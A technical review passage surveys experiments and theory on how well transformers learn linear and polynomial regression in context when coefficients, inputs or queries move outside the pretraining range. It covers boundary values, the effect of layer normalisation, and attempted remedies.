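Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, tested shifts that Garg and colleagues had not. They pretrained transformers with 12 and 16 layers on linear functions of ten inputs, again with standard Gaussian inputs. At test time they added 2 to every coordinate for a mild shift and 4 for a severe one. The typical input became about 2.2 times as long as in pretraining under the mild shift and 4.1 times as long under the severe one, which exceeds the largest scale in the earlier tests. The severe shift also clusters the inputs around a single point far from the origin. Least squares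 would still recover the function exactly from ten noiseless examples.

Garg and colleagues compared the transformers with a simpler network that treats the context as a set. It processes each input-output pair separately, averages the results, turns the average into an estimate of the coefficients, and combines that estimate with the query. The order of the examples is irrelevant in regression, and this network ignores it by design, while a transformer has to learn to ignore it from data.

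The set-based network nevertheless did worse than the transformers on familiar prompts. Under the mild shift, its errors became erratic, while theirs grew more gradually. Under the severe shift, both kinds of model lost the ability to learn from the context. Within each kind, the models that did best on familiar prompts were not reliably the best on shifted ones.

*Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, from later in 2023, makes a similar comparison between the transformer and DeepSet, another set-based network. It finds that both networks perform much like least squares on contexts of up to 50 examples. In one of its shifted tests, DeepSet no longer does, while the transformer stays closer to the classical methods.

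Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also explain why a good score on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of accuracy in these cases. They prove that for noiseless data and standard Gaussian coefficients, least squares has the lowest possible pretraining error. Because a Gaussian gives every prompt some probability, a network that reached this minimum should answer correctly everywhere. A trained network only comes close to it, and mistakes on prompts that almost never occur add almost nothing to the average error. Two networks with nearly equal pretraining errors can therefore behave very differently on a prompt full of distant inputs. To tell them apart, a test has to concentrate on prompts that were very improbable in pretraining. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz use this criterion to distinguish their shifts from those of Garg and colleagues.

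### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, kept the twenty inputs and 40 examples but drew the pretraining inputs only from a 10-dimensional subspace. The models did well on new prompts from that subspace but failed on prompts with inputs outside it, where least squares works equally well. This reverses the subspace test of Garg and colleagues, who trained their model on the whole space and then tested it on a smaller part.

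The failure is strong evidence against a general least squares procedure, but the test is very demanding. A transformer first multiplies each input by a learned matrix, and inputs from the subspace reveal almost nothing about how that matrix should treat the missing directions. A network that had learned to do regression perfectly inside the subspace could fail outside it for this reason alone. But Hill and colleagues got very similar results when they restricted the coefficients and let the inputs vary freely. In that version the model saw every input direction, but ten of them never affected the answer, so it could safely learn to ignore them.

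Hill and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests succeeded because the shift was between the context and the query, not between pretraining and testing. That is partly true of the orthant test but not of the skewed, subspace and scaling tests, where all the inputs in the test prompt follow a different distribution from those in pretraining.

The two groups also interpret the transformer's error on familiar prompts differently. Hill and colleagues emphasise that even on these prompts, its error with many examples is orders of magnitude above that of least squares. An NMSE of 0.0006 is close to zero compared with a useless model's NMSE of 1, but it is far larger than a computer's rounding error.

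In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) explicitly distinguish *statistical* least squares, where the goal is a low average error on some distribution of problems, from *numerical* least squares, where the goal is a procedure that is accurate almost to rounding error on problems of any kind. They trained transformers on problems with five unknowns and 20 equations. The gains from adding layers shrank, and models with 64 layers still had an MSE of about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent, which improves its estimate in repeated small steps, reaches about 10⁻¹⁴.

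Liu and colleagues then made the unknown coefficients ten times as large for a 12-layer model, and its MSE grew by a factor of 10⁸. Larger answers account for a factor of 100, since MSE squares the errors, which leaves a millionfold increase in relative error. In the tests of Garg and colleagues, tripling the coefficients had raised the relative error only about fivefold. The models thus seem to have tolerated larger coefficients only within a limited range. However, the 12-layer model's error was very small before the change, so the increase alone does not show that its predictions became useless.

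The sphere experiments of Goddard and colleagues give the most favourable evidence from this period. The transformers pretrained on wide caps performed much like least squares, though their error did not reach zero after ten examples. This is compatible with the failures that Hill and colleagues found, because even a narrow cap contains vectors with a component in every dimension, while a 10-dimensional subspace leaves out half the dimensions. The success of Goddard and colleagues with shorter coefficient vectors calls for more caution, because they report plain MSE, which falls automatically when the answers get smaller.

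Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites Hill and colleagues as a counterexample to the claim that a model must have learned a general procedure if it performs regression accurately in context, but adds no new test of linear regression. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) sets a transformer's weights by hand so that it approximates the least squares formula using layer normalisation. A trained transformer's output did not fully match that of the hand-built one. The queries in the experiment came from the same distribution as the context inputs, and the paper leaves queries from other distributions to future work.

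## Functions of one input: accuracy inside the training scale and failure beyond it

Plotting a model's predictions next to the true function, which is easy when the function has a single input, shows where the predictions go wrong as well as by how much. Two teams in Toulouse, with some members in common, made such plots. They also enlarged the coefficients by a factor of up to 10, whereas Garg and colleagues stopped at 3.

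### Straight lines with growing coefficients

*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* covers more than 30 transformers that learn straight lines f(x) = ax + b. They have between 1 and 18 layers, and each was pretrained on about 1.3 billion function values. In the main experiment, the pretraining inputs and both coefficients came from a standard Gaussian. The test inputs did too, but the test coefficients came from Gaussians with standard deviations that increased from 1 to 10.

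Least squares has zero error at every spread. The table gives the MSE of the other methods, leaving out the first two predictions in each prompt:

| Method | Spread 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 53.0 | 153.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 | 73.5 |
| Transformer, 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 64.6 |
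| Three nearest neighbours | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.75 | 4.01 |
| Always answering zero | 2.19 | 7.05 | 19.22 | 52.23 | 86.02 | 199.31 |

Some of this growth reflects the larger function values, which are the only reason the error of nearest neighbours grows. As a share of the error from always answering zero, the nearest-neighbours error stays between 1% and 2% at every spread, while the 12-layer transformer's error rises from almost zero to 37%.

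The transformer easily beats nearest neighbours at spreads of 1 and 2. At a spread of 3 the two are about equal, and at 10 the transformer's error is 18 times as large. The queries at that spread can't have been especially hard, because averaging three nearby values from the prompt gives a much smaller error.

### Where the predictions flatten

One 12-layer model was pretrained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5, so its pretraining values stayed between −30 and 30. Plots of its predictions on the line 9x show that it was roughly right as long as the true value was in that range. Beyond that, it predicted about 30 or −30, however large the true value was. The line reaches 30 at an input of about 3.3, which is within the range of pretraining inputs, so the flattening doesn't require an unusual input.

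*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* found such boundary values in every transformer it tested, including attention-only ones. In these models, predictions follow the function between the boundary values. Somewhat beyond them, predictions stay near the boundary value. Much further out, predictions become erratic but remain between the two boundary values.

The paper's conjecture is that a model memorises the largest and smallest values in its pretraining data and treats them as limits. This is consistent with the model just described. Of its 1.3 billion pretraining values, about 17,000 would have been above 29 and the largest very close to 30.

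The most extreme training value explains the boundary value less well for the Gaussian models. On the line 10x, the output of a 12-layer model flattened at about ±13.7 and that of a 6-layer model at about ±12, although both had the same pretraining distribution. A rough calculation suggests that each model's training data would have included about 500 values beyond ±13.7, with the largest near 20. The boundary value may therefore also depend on the network and on how often large values occurred in training.

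In the later of the two studies, Naim and colleagues kept the context fixed and moved only the query further and further out. The predictions again levelled off at finite values, whatever the true function and the context. In a variant of their model for straight lines, the limits were −0.39 for large positive queries and 0.15 for large negative ones. Pretraining values ranged from −2 to 2, so these limits can't be memorised extremes of the training data. "Boundary value" therefore refers to both a ceiling on predictions for steep functions and a limit that predictions approach for distant queries. Both involve the network's final normalisation, but it doesn't fully explain them.

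### ICL1 and ICL2

Both studies conclude that their models learn functions in context in one sense but not in another. Naim and colleagues define the two senses precisely. For a polynomial g of degree at most n, take a context of at least n + 1 examples and require the prediction to be within a fixed tolerance of the true value at the query. The two standards differ in when this must hold:

- **ICL1**, or in-distribution in-context learning, requires this when the function, the context inputs and the query all come from the pretraining distributions.
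- **ICL2**, or distribution-independent in-context learning, requires it for every function in the family, every query and every context that determines the function.

Least squares meets the second standard in exact arithmetic. It would not quite meet it on a real computer, because the allowed contexts include two inputs a billionth apart with a query at a billion, where rounding errors would exceed any reasonable tolerance.

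ICL2 is also pass or fail. A model fails it whether it breaks down at twice its pretraining scale or stays accurate up to a hundred times that scale. Knowing the scale at which a model breaks down, and how large its errors are, is therefore more informative than knowing that it does not meet ICL2.

### Polynomials of degree 1 to 6

Naim and colleagues measured this for polynomials. They pretrained a separate 12-layer model for each degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In their main test, they kept the inputs in that range but drew the coefficients uniformly between −σ and σ, with the spread σ again growing from 1 to 10. Only the functions therefore went outside their pretraining range, while the queries stayed inside the pretraining input range and usually inside the range of the context inputs too.

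| Error | Spread 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1, MSE | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Degree 1, NMSE | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Degree 3, NMSE | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Degree 6, NMSE | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They call the result a "cliff-shaped collapse", which is a fair description of the loss of precision because the NMSE for straight lines rises a thousandfold between spreads of 1 and 2. But the NMSE at a spread of 2 is still only 0.02, so the typical error is about 14% of the typical answer. Predictions then worsen gradually, and at a spread of 10 they are still slightly better than always answering zero.

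The models perform similarly at every degree, which is surprising if accuracy depends on each coefficient being in the training range. At a spread of 2, a quarter of the test lines have both coefficients between −1 and 1. Fewer than 1% of the degree-6 polynomials have all seven coefficients in that range, yet NMSE is no higher for degree 6 than for lines. The overall size of the function's values may matter more than the number of coefficients outside the training range.

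Naim and colleagues also compared the transformer with kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between the query and each context input. The simplest, Nadaraya–Watson regression, averages the context values, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the query. Its MSE was 0.023 at a spread of 1 and 2.75 at a spread of 10. Both are 5% to 6% of the error from always answering zero. As with nearest neighbours, the transformer was better at a spread of 2 and worse at 3. Kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel had an MSE of only 0.0023 at a spread of 10.

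These methods are all scale equivariant: if every value in the context doubles, so does the prediction. Their relative error therefore cannot change when all the coefficients grow together. To test the transformer for this property, Naim and colleagues multiplied all the context values by a factor α and compared the average size of the predictions before and after:

$$r(\alpha)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\text{prediction from values }\alpha y_i|}{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,|\text{prediction from values }y_i|}$$

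This ratio is 1 for least squares, but for the transformer it fell well below 1 as α grew, so the predictions grew more slowly than the values in the prompt. A model that had learned a general rule for fitting lines would not do this, because the units of the output would not affect how well it fits.

### Moving the inputs

Because the main test does not show how the models handle unfamiliar inputs, both studies also varied the spread of the inputs and coefficients together and plotted the errors as heat maps. For models pretrained on narrow ranges, the error grew quickly as the test moved away from those ranges. However, the maps use unnormalised errors, and polynomials grow very fast with their input. For a cubic, widening both ranges from ±1 to ±10 raises the MSE of always answering zero from 0.56 to almost 5 million. The maps therefore show where the errors are large, but not how much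 of the increase is due to the model.

In a cleaner test, Naim and colleagues pretrained a model on straight lines with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The error rose sharply as soon as the inputs entered the new interval. The new inputs are no larger in magnitude than the old ones, so their size can't explain the failure. Hill and colleagues found something similar for functions of twenty inputs, where their models failed on input vectors of familiar size that pointed in directions missing from pretraining.

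In another experiment, Naim and colleagues left a gap in the pretraining coefficients. They drew both a and b from either [−1, 0] or [1, 2], and the inputs from [0, 1]. They then tested the line 1.5x + 1.5 on intervals that moved gradually out of the pretraining input range, and the predictions failed abruptly when the inputs became unfamiliar. They take this as evidence that the model recognises familiar sequences and has no general representation of a line. But the coefficients of the test line are inside the pretraining range, so the experiment is a second test of unfamiliar inputs. A line such as 0.5x + 0.5, whose coefficients fall in the gap, would have tested whether the model can interpolate between the two groups of coefficients.

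#### Ten inputs

To check whether the failure was limited to polynomials of one input, Naim and colleagues pretrained a transformer on random neural networks with 100 hidden units, no constant terms, and ten inputs, each between −1 and 1. Even on familiar prompts, the transformer was far from exact, with an NMSE of 0.23.

Multiplying the function's values by 10 at test time raised the NMSE to 0.79. Multiplying the inputs by only 3 raised it to 0.77, and at larger input multiples it stayed close to the NMSE of always answering zero.

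Scaling the inputs also scales the function values, since tripling every input to a network of this kind without constant terms exactly triples its output. Scaling the inputs or the values by the same factor therefore produces identical function values, and only the inputs differ. A factor of 3 on the inputs did nearly as much damage as a factor of 10 on the values alone, so most of that damage must come from the inputs. Garg and colleagues' scaling tests support this, because tripling the inputs hurt their model far more than tripling the coefficients.

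#### A small model that follows the least squares line

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, got a better result with a two-layer linear-attention transformer trained on noisy lines with Gaussian inputs and coefficients. The training target was the least squares prediction, not the true value. In the best of ten runs, the model's predictions stayed very close to the least squares line as the query moved from −4 to 4, for both of two fixed contexts of 50 examples.

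This extrapolates beyond the context, since the largest of 50 Gaussian inputs is typically a little above 2. It extrapolates less far beyond pretraining, since 5,000 training prompts would have included about 13 queries beyond ±3, though probably none beyond ±4. The coefficients stayed within the pretraining distribution, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures on steeper lines.

### Attempted remedies

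The most obvious remedy is to pretrain on a wider range. Naim and colleagues pretrained models on straight lines with inputs and coefficients between −a and a, for four values of a, and tested all of them on inputs between −1 and 1. In the table, the second column gives the average squared function value in pretraining, and the last column gives the error at a spread of 1 divided by that average.

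| Pretraining range | Average squared value in pretraining | MSE, spread 1 | MSE, spread 5 | MSE, spread 10 | Error at spread 1 relative to pretraining values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 | 0.002% |
| ±5 | 78 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 0.01% |
| ±10 | 1,144 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.01% |
| ±100 | 11 million | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 | 0.02% |

A wider pretraining range helps with large coefficients but makes the model less precise on small functions. At a spread of 10, widening the range from ±1 to ±10 reduces the MSE from 27 to 0.49. At a spread of 1, the same change increases the error from 0.000009 to 0.13, which is 29% of the error of always answering zero. With a range of ±100, the model is useless throughout this test, although every test function is within its pretraining range.

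*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* found the same pattern with Gaussian models and described it as a dilemma between range and precision. It also checked whether the wide models had seen too few small examples. One model was trained on ±1 for 100,000 steps and another on ±5 for 500,000, so both saw about the same number of inputs between −1 and 1. The results were much as before, which suggests that precision depends on the proportion of small examples, not their number.

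This may be because pretraining minimises the squared error averaged over all functions, and functions with large values dominate that average. For the model with a range of ±100, an MSE of 2,218 is only 0.02% of the average squared value (last column of the table), so there is little pressure to reduce it. The three wide models are about equally precise relative to the values in their pretraining data. The dilemma may therefore come partly from how the training objective weights errors, and not entirely from a limit of transformers. This is an inference from the published errors, but it is consistent with the caution of Naim and colleagues, who decline to treat the failure at ±100 as evidence about the architecture because the targets in that setting are so much larger and more variable.

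Other changes to the training helped less:

- **Longer training.** The error on familiar prompts levelled off well before the end of pretraining. Naim and colleagues infer that more steps would not help with unfamiliar functions either, but they tracked only the error on familiar ones.
- **Structured training.** They tried teaching the two building blocks of a line separately, using constants a and lines bx through the origin. At a spread of 1 the error was already 0.11, and at 10 it was 45, about the same as always answering zero. Using several fixed mixtures of the two blocks gave 0.01 and 44. Since both models were much worse than the standard one on familiar functions, their failure on larger ones reveals little about extrapolation.
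- **Sorted prompts.** *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* put the inputs in increasing order. For a 12-layer Gaussian model this reduced the MSE at a spread of 10 from 74 to 59, but at a spread of 4 the error was slightly higher than without sorting.

Replacing the linear maps at the network's input and output with small neural networks made little difference, and changing the order in which the model was trained on different degrees did not remove the failure.

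#### Rescaling the values

If large values are the problem, rescaling them might help. Naim and colleagues also tried this, dividing the values in each prompt by their typical size and multiplying the prediction by the same number afterwards. Predictions improved for very large coefficients but got worse for small and moderately large ones. At a spread of 1, the MSE rose from 0.000009 to 0.10.

Rescaling makes the procedure scale equivariant, so its MSE should grow only with the square of the spread. At a spread of 10, its MSE should be about 10, compared with 27 for the standard model, and the two errors should be about equal at a spread between 3 and 4. The benefit therefore comes from removing the dependence on scale, but the resulting model is still rather poor.

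A hybrid model avoids this drawback. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 numbers, or features. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that discourages large coefficients, then fits the context values to those features. The MSE was 0.0007 at a spread of 1 and 0.08 at a spread of 10, in both cases about 0.2% of the error of always answering zero. The hybrid extrapolates to larger coefficients because its designers built the fitting rule into it. Naim and colleagues note that this requires knowing in advance which rule is appropriate.

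### Why Garg and colleagues found a milder failure

Garg and colleagues' model handled coefficients three times their usual size much better than Naim and colleagues' model for straight lines did. Architecture and code probably don't explain the difference, because both models have the standard architecture described earlier and Naim and colleagues built on Garg and colleagues' code. The Gaussian models from *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* are a useful intermediate case, because they have one input but the same kind of pretraining distribution as Garg and colleagues' model.

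| Experiment, with coefficients scaled by 3 | Inputs | Pretraining distribution | MSE | Always answering zero | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naim and colleagues, degree 1 | 1 | uniform | 0.62 | 4 | 0.15 |
| *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* | 1 | Gaussian | 0.3 | 19 | 0.02 |
| Garg and colleagues | 20 | Gaussian | 0.56 | 180 | 0.003 |

The unnormalised errors of the first and last experiments are nearly the same, so the large difference appears only in the NMSE.

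Most of the difference probably comes from using a uniform rather than a Gaussian distribution. With one input, switching from uniform to Gaussian changes the NMSE by a factor of about 10. A uniform distribution is bounded, so Naim and colleagues' model was never trained on a value above 2, and about 36% of the values in the tripled test exceed that. A Gaussian has tails, so pretraining includes some large functions. By a rough calculation, fewer than 0.1% of the tripled values in the one-input Gaussian test exceed the largest value from pretraining, compared with about 1% in Garg and colleagues' test.

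Neither these shares nor the rarity of the test functions in pretraining explains why the twenty-input model did better than the one-input Gaussian model. With two Gaussian coefficients, about 4,000 of the 32 million pretraining functions are as large as a typical tripled one. With twenty coefficients, practically none are, because the length of a Gaussian vector varies little when it has many entries. So Garg and colleagues' twenty-input model did better even though its test functions were further from those in pretraining.

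The number of inputs may make a difference, but the measurements also differ in a way that favours Garg and colleagues. Their figure is for prompts with 40 examples, whereas the Toulouse figures average over all context lengths long enough to determine the function. The function families differ too, since the lines have an intercept, unlike the twenty-input functions.

Garg and colleagues' milder result also covers a narrower range. The one-input Gaussian model also had a low NMSE, 0.02, at a spread of 3, but it reached 0.37 at a spread of 10. Their model might have deteriorated in the same way if they had scaled the coefficients further.

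## How the architecture limits predictions outside the training range

Least squares fits a line equally well at any scale, but the transformers described above do not. This may be partly because of the operations that make up a transformer, whose effects are easiest to see in a network small enough to solve by hand.

### One layer of linear attention

A single layer of linear attention is enough for one step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed by writing down weights that carry it out exactly. For functions y = wx of one input, the derivation takes a few lines. Let u be a guess at the slope, and measure its squared error on the n context pairs:

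$$L(u)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u x_i-y_i)^2$$

Starting from u = 0, one downhill step of size η gives the slope

$$\hat u=\eta\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i y_i$$

and the prediction at a query x is û·x. An attention layer produces the same number if the score between the query and example i is x·xᵢ and the example's v is ηyᵢ/n. This is the formula from Letey's analysis, with the step size η in the place of Γ.

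Since yᵢ = wxᵢ, the fitted slope is also

$$\hat u=\eta\, m\, w,\qquad m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^2$$

The fitted slope is correct when η equals 1/m. If the true slope w doubles, the fitted slope doubles too. If only the query doubles, m stays the same and the prediction correctly doubles. But if every input in the prompt grows by a factor c, m grows by c², and the fitted slope becomes c² times the true slope. Tripling the inputs makes the fitted slope nine times the true one and gives an NMSE of (9 − 1)², or 64. With inputs at a third of their usual size, the fitted slope is a ninth of the true one and the NMSE is 0.79.

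Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on linear functions of ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, with ten examples per prompt. Apart from a simple rescaling, training produced the weights they had written down. They then tested the layer on a wider input range and on larger coefficients, and its errors matched those of gradient descent in both tests. With wider inputs, the layer and gradient descent both deteriorated quickly, because the step size suited inputs between −1 and 1. A network can therefore run a learning algorithm and still fail outside its pretraining range if pretraining has fixed a setting such as the step size.

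This weakens one argument against the gradient-descent interpretation. Naim and colleagues argue that a model running such an algorithm should not collapse under a moderate change of scale. That is true for larger coefficients, because one gradient step from zero is exactly proportional to the function values in the context, but it is not true for larger inputs.

### How pretraining sets the step size

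*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves which weights a single linear-attention layer reaches when it trains on unlimited Gaussian prompts. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a particular kind of starting point. For one input with variance λ and pretraining prompts of N examples, the resulting step size is

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\lambda\,(1+2/N)}$$

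This step is slightly smaller than 1/λ because m varies from prompt to prompt, and a smaller step reduces the error from overshooting. At N = 40, the fitted slopes are on average about 5% too small. The NMSE on in-distribution prompts of the same length is 2/(N + 2), or 0.048, so even on these prompts the layer is far less accurate than a deep transformer.

The same analysis covers other shifts. If the context is long, the layer tolerates any coefficient vector and noisy values. It also tolerates a query from a different distribution if the query does not depend on the context inputs.

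The linear attention layer's prediction scales in proportion to the context values because of its training as well as its architecture. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) write out the full prediction as a sum of four terms. One is the gradient step, and another contains the sum of the squared values, so it would quadruple if the values doubled. In the training that *Trained Transformers* analyses, the weights that produce the extra terms start at zero and stay there.

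Varying the input scale during pretraining does not fix the input failure, because no single step size suits every prompt. *Trained Transformers* considers the case where each coordinate's variance λ is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For very long prompts, the best fixed step size is then the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6. With this step size, the layer's average prediction is a third of the true value, and the slope is right only in prompts with a variance of exactly 3. Prompts with large inputs have large errors and dominate the squared loss, much as functions with large values probably did in the wide-range experiments on straight lines. To predict correctly at every scale, the layer would have to compute the step size from the context.

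### More layers

A second layer can take a second step. If every layer uses the same step size, the remaining error in the slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηm each time, so after K layers it is

$$w-\hat u_K=(1-\eta m)^K\,w$$

Extra steps reduce the error on small inputs but increase it rapidly on large ones. If the step size η is right for the usual scale and the inputs shrink to a third, one step leaves 89% of the error and 12 steps leave (8/9)¹², or 24%. If the inputs triple instead, each step multiplies the error by −8.

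The model of Garg and colleagues shows the opposite pattern, with an NMSE of 0.064 when inputs are tripled and 2.7 when they are scaled down to a third of their usual size. The error on the smaller inputs is hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent. Any fixed step size that is stable at the usual scale is also stable for smaller inputs, so a step that is too small for them can leave the fit incomplete but cannot make it worse than always answering zero.

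Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper models do not run plain gradient descent. Trained networks with two and five linear-attention layers did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step closely matched the networks, including outside the training range. The match was worse when they added softmax and layer normalisation, which standard transformers use.

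Whether pretraining favors a more general method depends on the prompts. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, prove that for Gaussian coefficients, stacked layers cannot outperform a single layer that passes on the same total amount of information. Their proof assumes very long contexts and one fixed input distribution, so a constant divisor works as well as a computed one. They cite work by Bordelon and colleagues in which depth helped once the input covariance varied between prompts.

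Experiments with full-sized transformers in *Trained Transformers* are consistent with this. GPT-2-style models pretrained on inputs with one fixed covariance failed when random input variances were four or nine times as large. Models pretrained on varying covariances did better but did not match least squares at nine times the variance.

In the same experiments, the error rose sharply when the prompt contained more examples than the prompts used in pretraining. The paper conjectures that the cause is the position encodings, learned vectors that mark each place in the prompt. The encodings for places beyond the pretraining length are never trained, so they keep their random initial values.

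### Division by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it can supply the division that linear attention lacks. Hagiwara uses layer normalisation to build a two-layer linear-attention network that computes the least squares line.

Write V for the variance of the context inputs and C for their covariance with the function values, so that the least squares slope is C/V. The first layer subtracts the averages. At the query position, the second layer then builds a vector of four numbers,

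$$(V,\;a,\;-a,\;-V),\qquad a=\frac{C\,(x-\bar x)}{\sqrt2\,RN}$$

where x̄ is the average context input, N the number of examples and R a large constant in the weights. Because a is tiny, the standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly V/√2. Normalising therefore divides a by V, which leaves the least squares slope times (x − x̄), scaled down by RN. The readout multiplies by RN to undo the scaling.

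This works only while a stays small. The exact standard deviation is √((V² + a²)/2), so if the true slope is b and the query is a distance t from x̄, the slope part of the prediction is

$$\frac{bt}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{(bt)^2}{2R^2N^2}}}$$

With R = 100 and N = 50, this is almost exact at bt = 100 but cannot exceed about 7,071. Normalisation thus lets the network follow the right rule over a wide range, but also limits its output to a maximum that depends on the size of the weights. Hagiwara found the same mechanism in a trained network, but only after giving it least squares predictions as targets and penalising large weights.

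### Why a final normalisation bounds the output

Naim and colleagues prove that the final normalisation in a standard transformer is enough to bound the prediction. The proof for a linear readout has four steps.

1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a vector whose entries have an average square of at most 1. If it has d entries, its length is at most √d, which is 16 for the usual 256.
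2. The learned rescaling γ multiplies each entry and the learned shift β adds a fixed vector. The length is now at most 16 times the largest entry of γ in absolute value, plus the length of β.
3. The readout takes the dot product with a fixed vector v, so the prediction can be no larger than the length of v times that limit. Call the result B. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.
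4. Every non-constant polynomial exceeds B by any chosen margin if the query is far enough out. If B is 30 and the function is 2x + 1, for example, the error at x = 20 is at least 11.

No such model can meet the ICL2 standard on the whole line, however it was trained. The proof also covers RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that does not subtract the mean. Models with RMSNorm had boundary values too.

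The theorem does not determine how large B is. In the main test on straight lines, inputs stay between −1 and 1 and coefficients reach at most 10, so no function value exceeds 20. Models with the same architecture produced values that large when pretrained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5. The failure in the main test must therefore depend partly on the weights learned in training.

### Removing the limit

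If the network computed the right answer internally and the normalisation only clipped it, removing the normalisation should improve the predictions. Naim and colleagues tested this change and several others on straight lines. The table gives the MSE as the spread of the coefficients grows.

| Model | Spread 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
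| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,558 |
| Retrained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Attention flattened after training | 0.01 | 0.87 | 4.90 | 31.97 |
| Retrained with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Retrained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Two layers of attention only | 0.00 | 0.83 | 6.26 | 39.17 |
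| Set-based network | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 4 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Removing the normalisation from a trained model makes its predictions poor even on familiar functions. This is weak evidence about what the model computes internally, because its readout was trained only on normalised vectors. Retraining the model without normalisation is a fairer test. The retrained model performed as well as the standard one on familiar functions and no better on steep ones, so clipping at the output cannot be the main cause of the errors in this test.

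Naim and colleagues also doubled the final rescaling γ after training, which reduced the MSE at spread 10 from 27 to 17 but raised it at spread 1 from almost zero to 0.73. The simplest explanation is that the model's predictions are too small for steep lines, so scaling up every prediction improves those and makes others worse. Retraining with γ fixed at 2 gave an MSE of 38.7 at spread 10. Little can be concluded from this result because a network can cancel a larger γ by learning smaller readout weights.

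#### Why the retrained model does not scale its predictions

The ratio r(α) described earlier, which is 1 for any scale-equivariant rule, fell well below 1 for the retrained model too. A value far below 1 shows that the rule is wrong, although a value of 1 would not prove that the predictions are right, because the ratio compares only average sizes.

The layer equations given earlier imply that the ratio had to fall eventually. Naim and colleagues point out that normalisation inside the layers does not bound the residual stream, because the un-normalised input passes around it. At the query position, however, that un-normalised input is the query alone. The function values in the context can reach this position only through attention, which works on normalised vectors and averages them. The MLPs receive normalised vectors too. Everything that the layers add to the stream therefore has a fixed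 maximum size, and without the final normalisation the prediction has the form

$$\hat y = s\,x + (\text{a bounded term})$$

where the number s depends only on the embedding and the readout. Only the bounded term depends on the context.

As a result, the prediction for a given query cannot keep growing with the values in the context, so r(α) must fall towards zero, and the prediction for a distant query grows at the same rate s for every context. Retraining without the final normalisation therefore replaces a plateau with a straight line whose slope does not depend on the examples.

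Like the theorem, this argument is about the extremes and does not determine where the failure starts. The set-based network in the table suggests that the early errors have a different source, because it did worse than the transformer on steep lines even though nothing in it bounds the output. It averages over the pairs, like the network Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested, and it has neither attention nor normalisation.

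### Attention on too few examples

Naim and colleagues propose a second cause, in the attention that carries information from the examples to the query. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. If the highest of n scores exceeds every other by at least Δ, then each other weight is at most e^(−Δ) times the largest. The weights sum to 1, so

$$a_{\max}\ge\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

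A prompt with 40 input-output pairs and a query has 81 positions. If the highest attention score exceeds every other score by at least 5, softmax gives that position at least 65% of the weight. If the difference is at least 10, the position gets at least 99.6%.

To measure how many positions a head effectively uses, Naim and colleagues compute the effective context size,

$$\mathrm{ECS}=\frac{1}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

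The effective context size equals n when all n attention weights are the same and 1 when a single position has all the weight. In one experiment, the context stayed in distribution while the query was drawn from increasingly wide ranges. In the first layer of the model for straight lines, the gap between the top two attention scores grew, and the average effective context size fell to about 1.8 when queries came from between −9 and 9. Weights of two thirds and one third on two positions would give this value. On familiar prompts, by contrast, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* found nearly uniform weights over most of the prompt in the last layer of a similar model.

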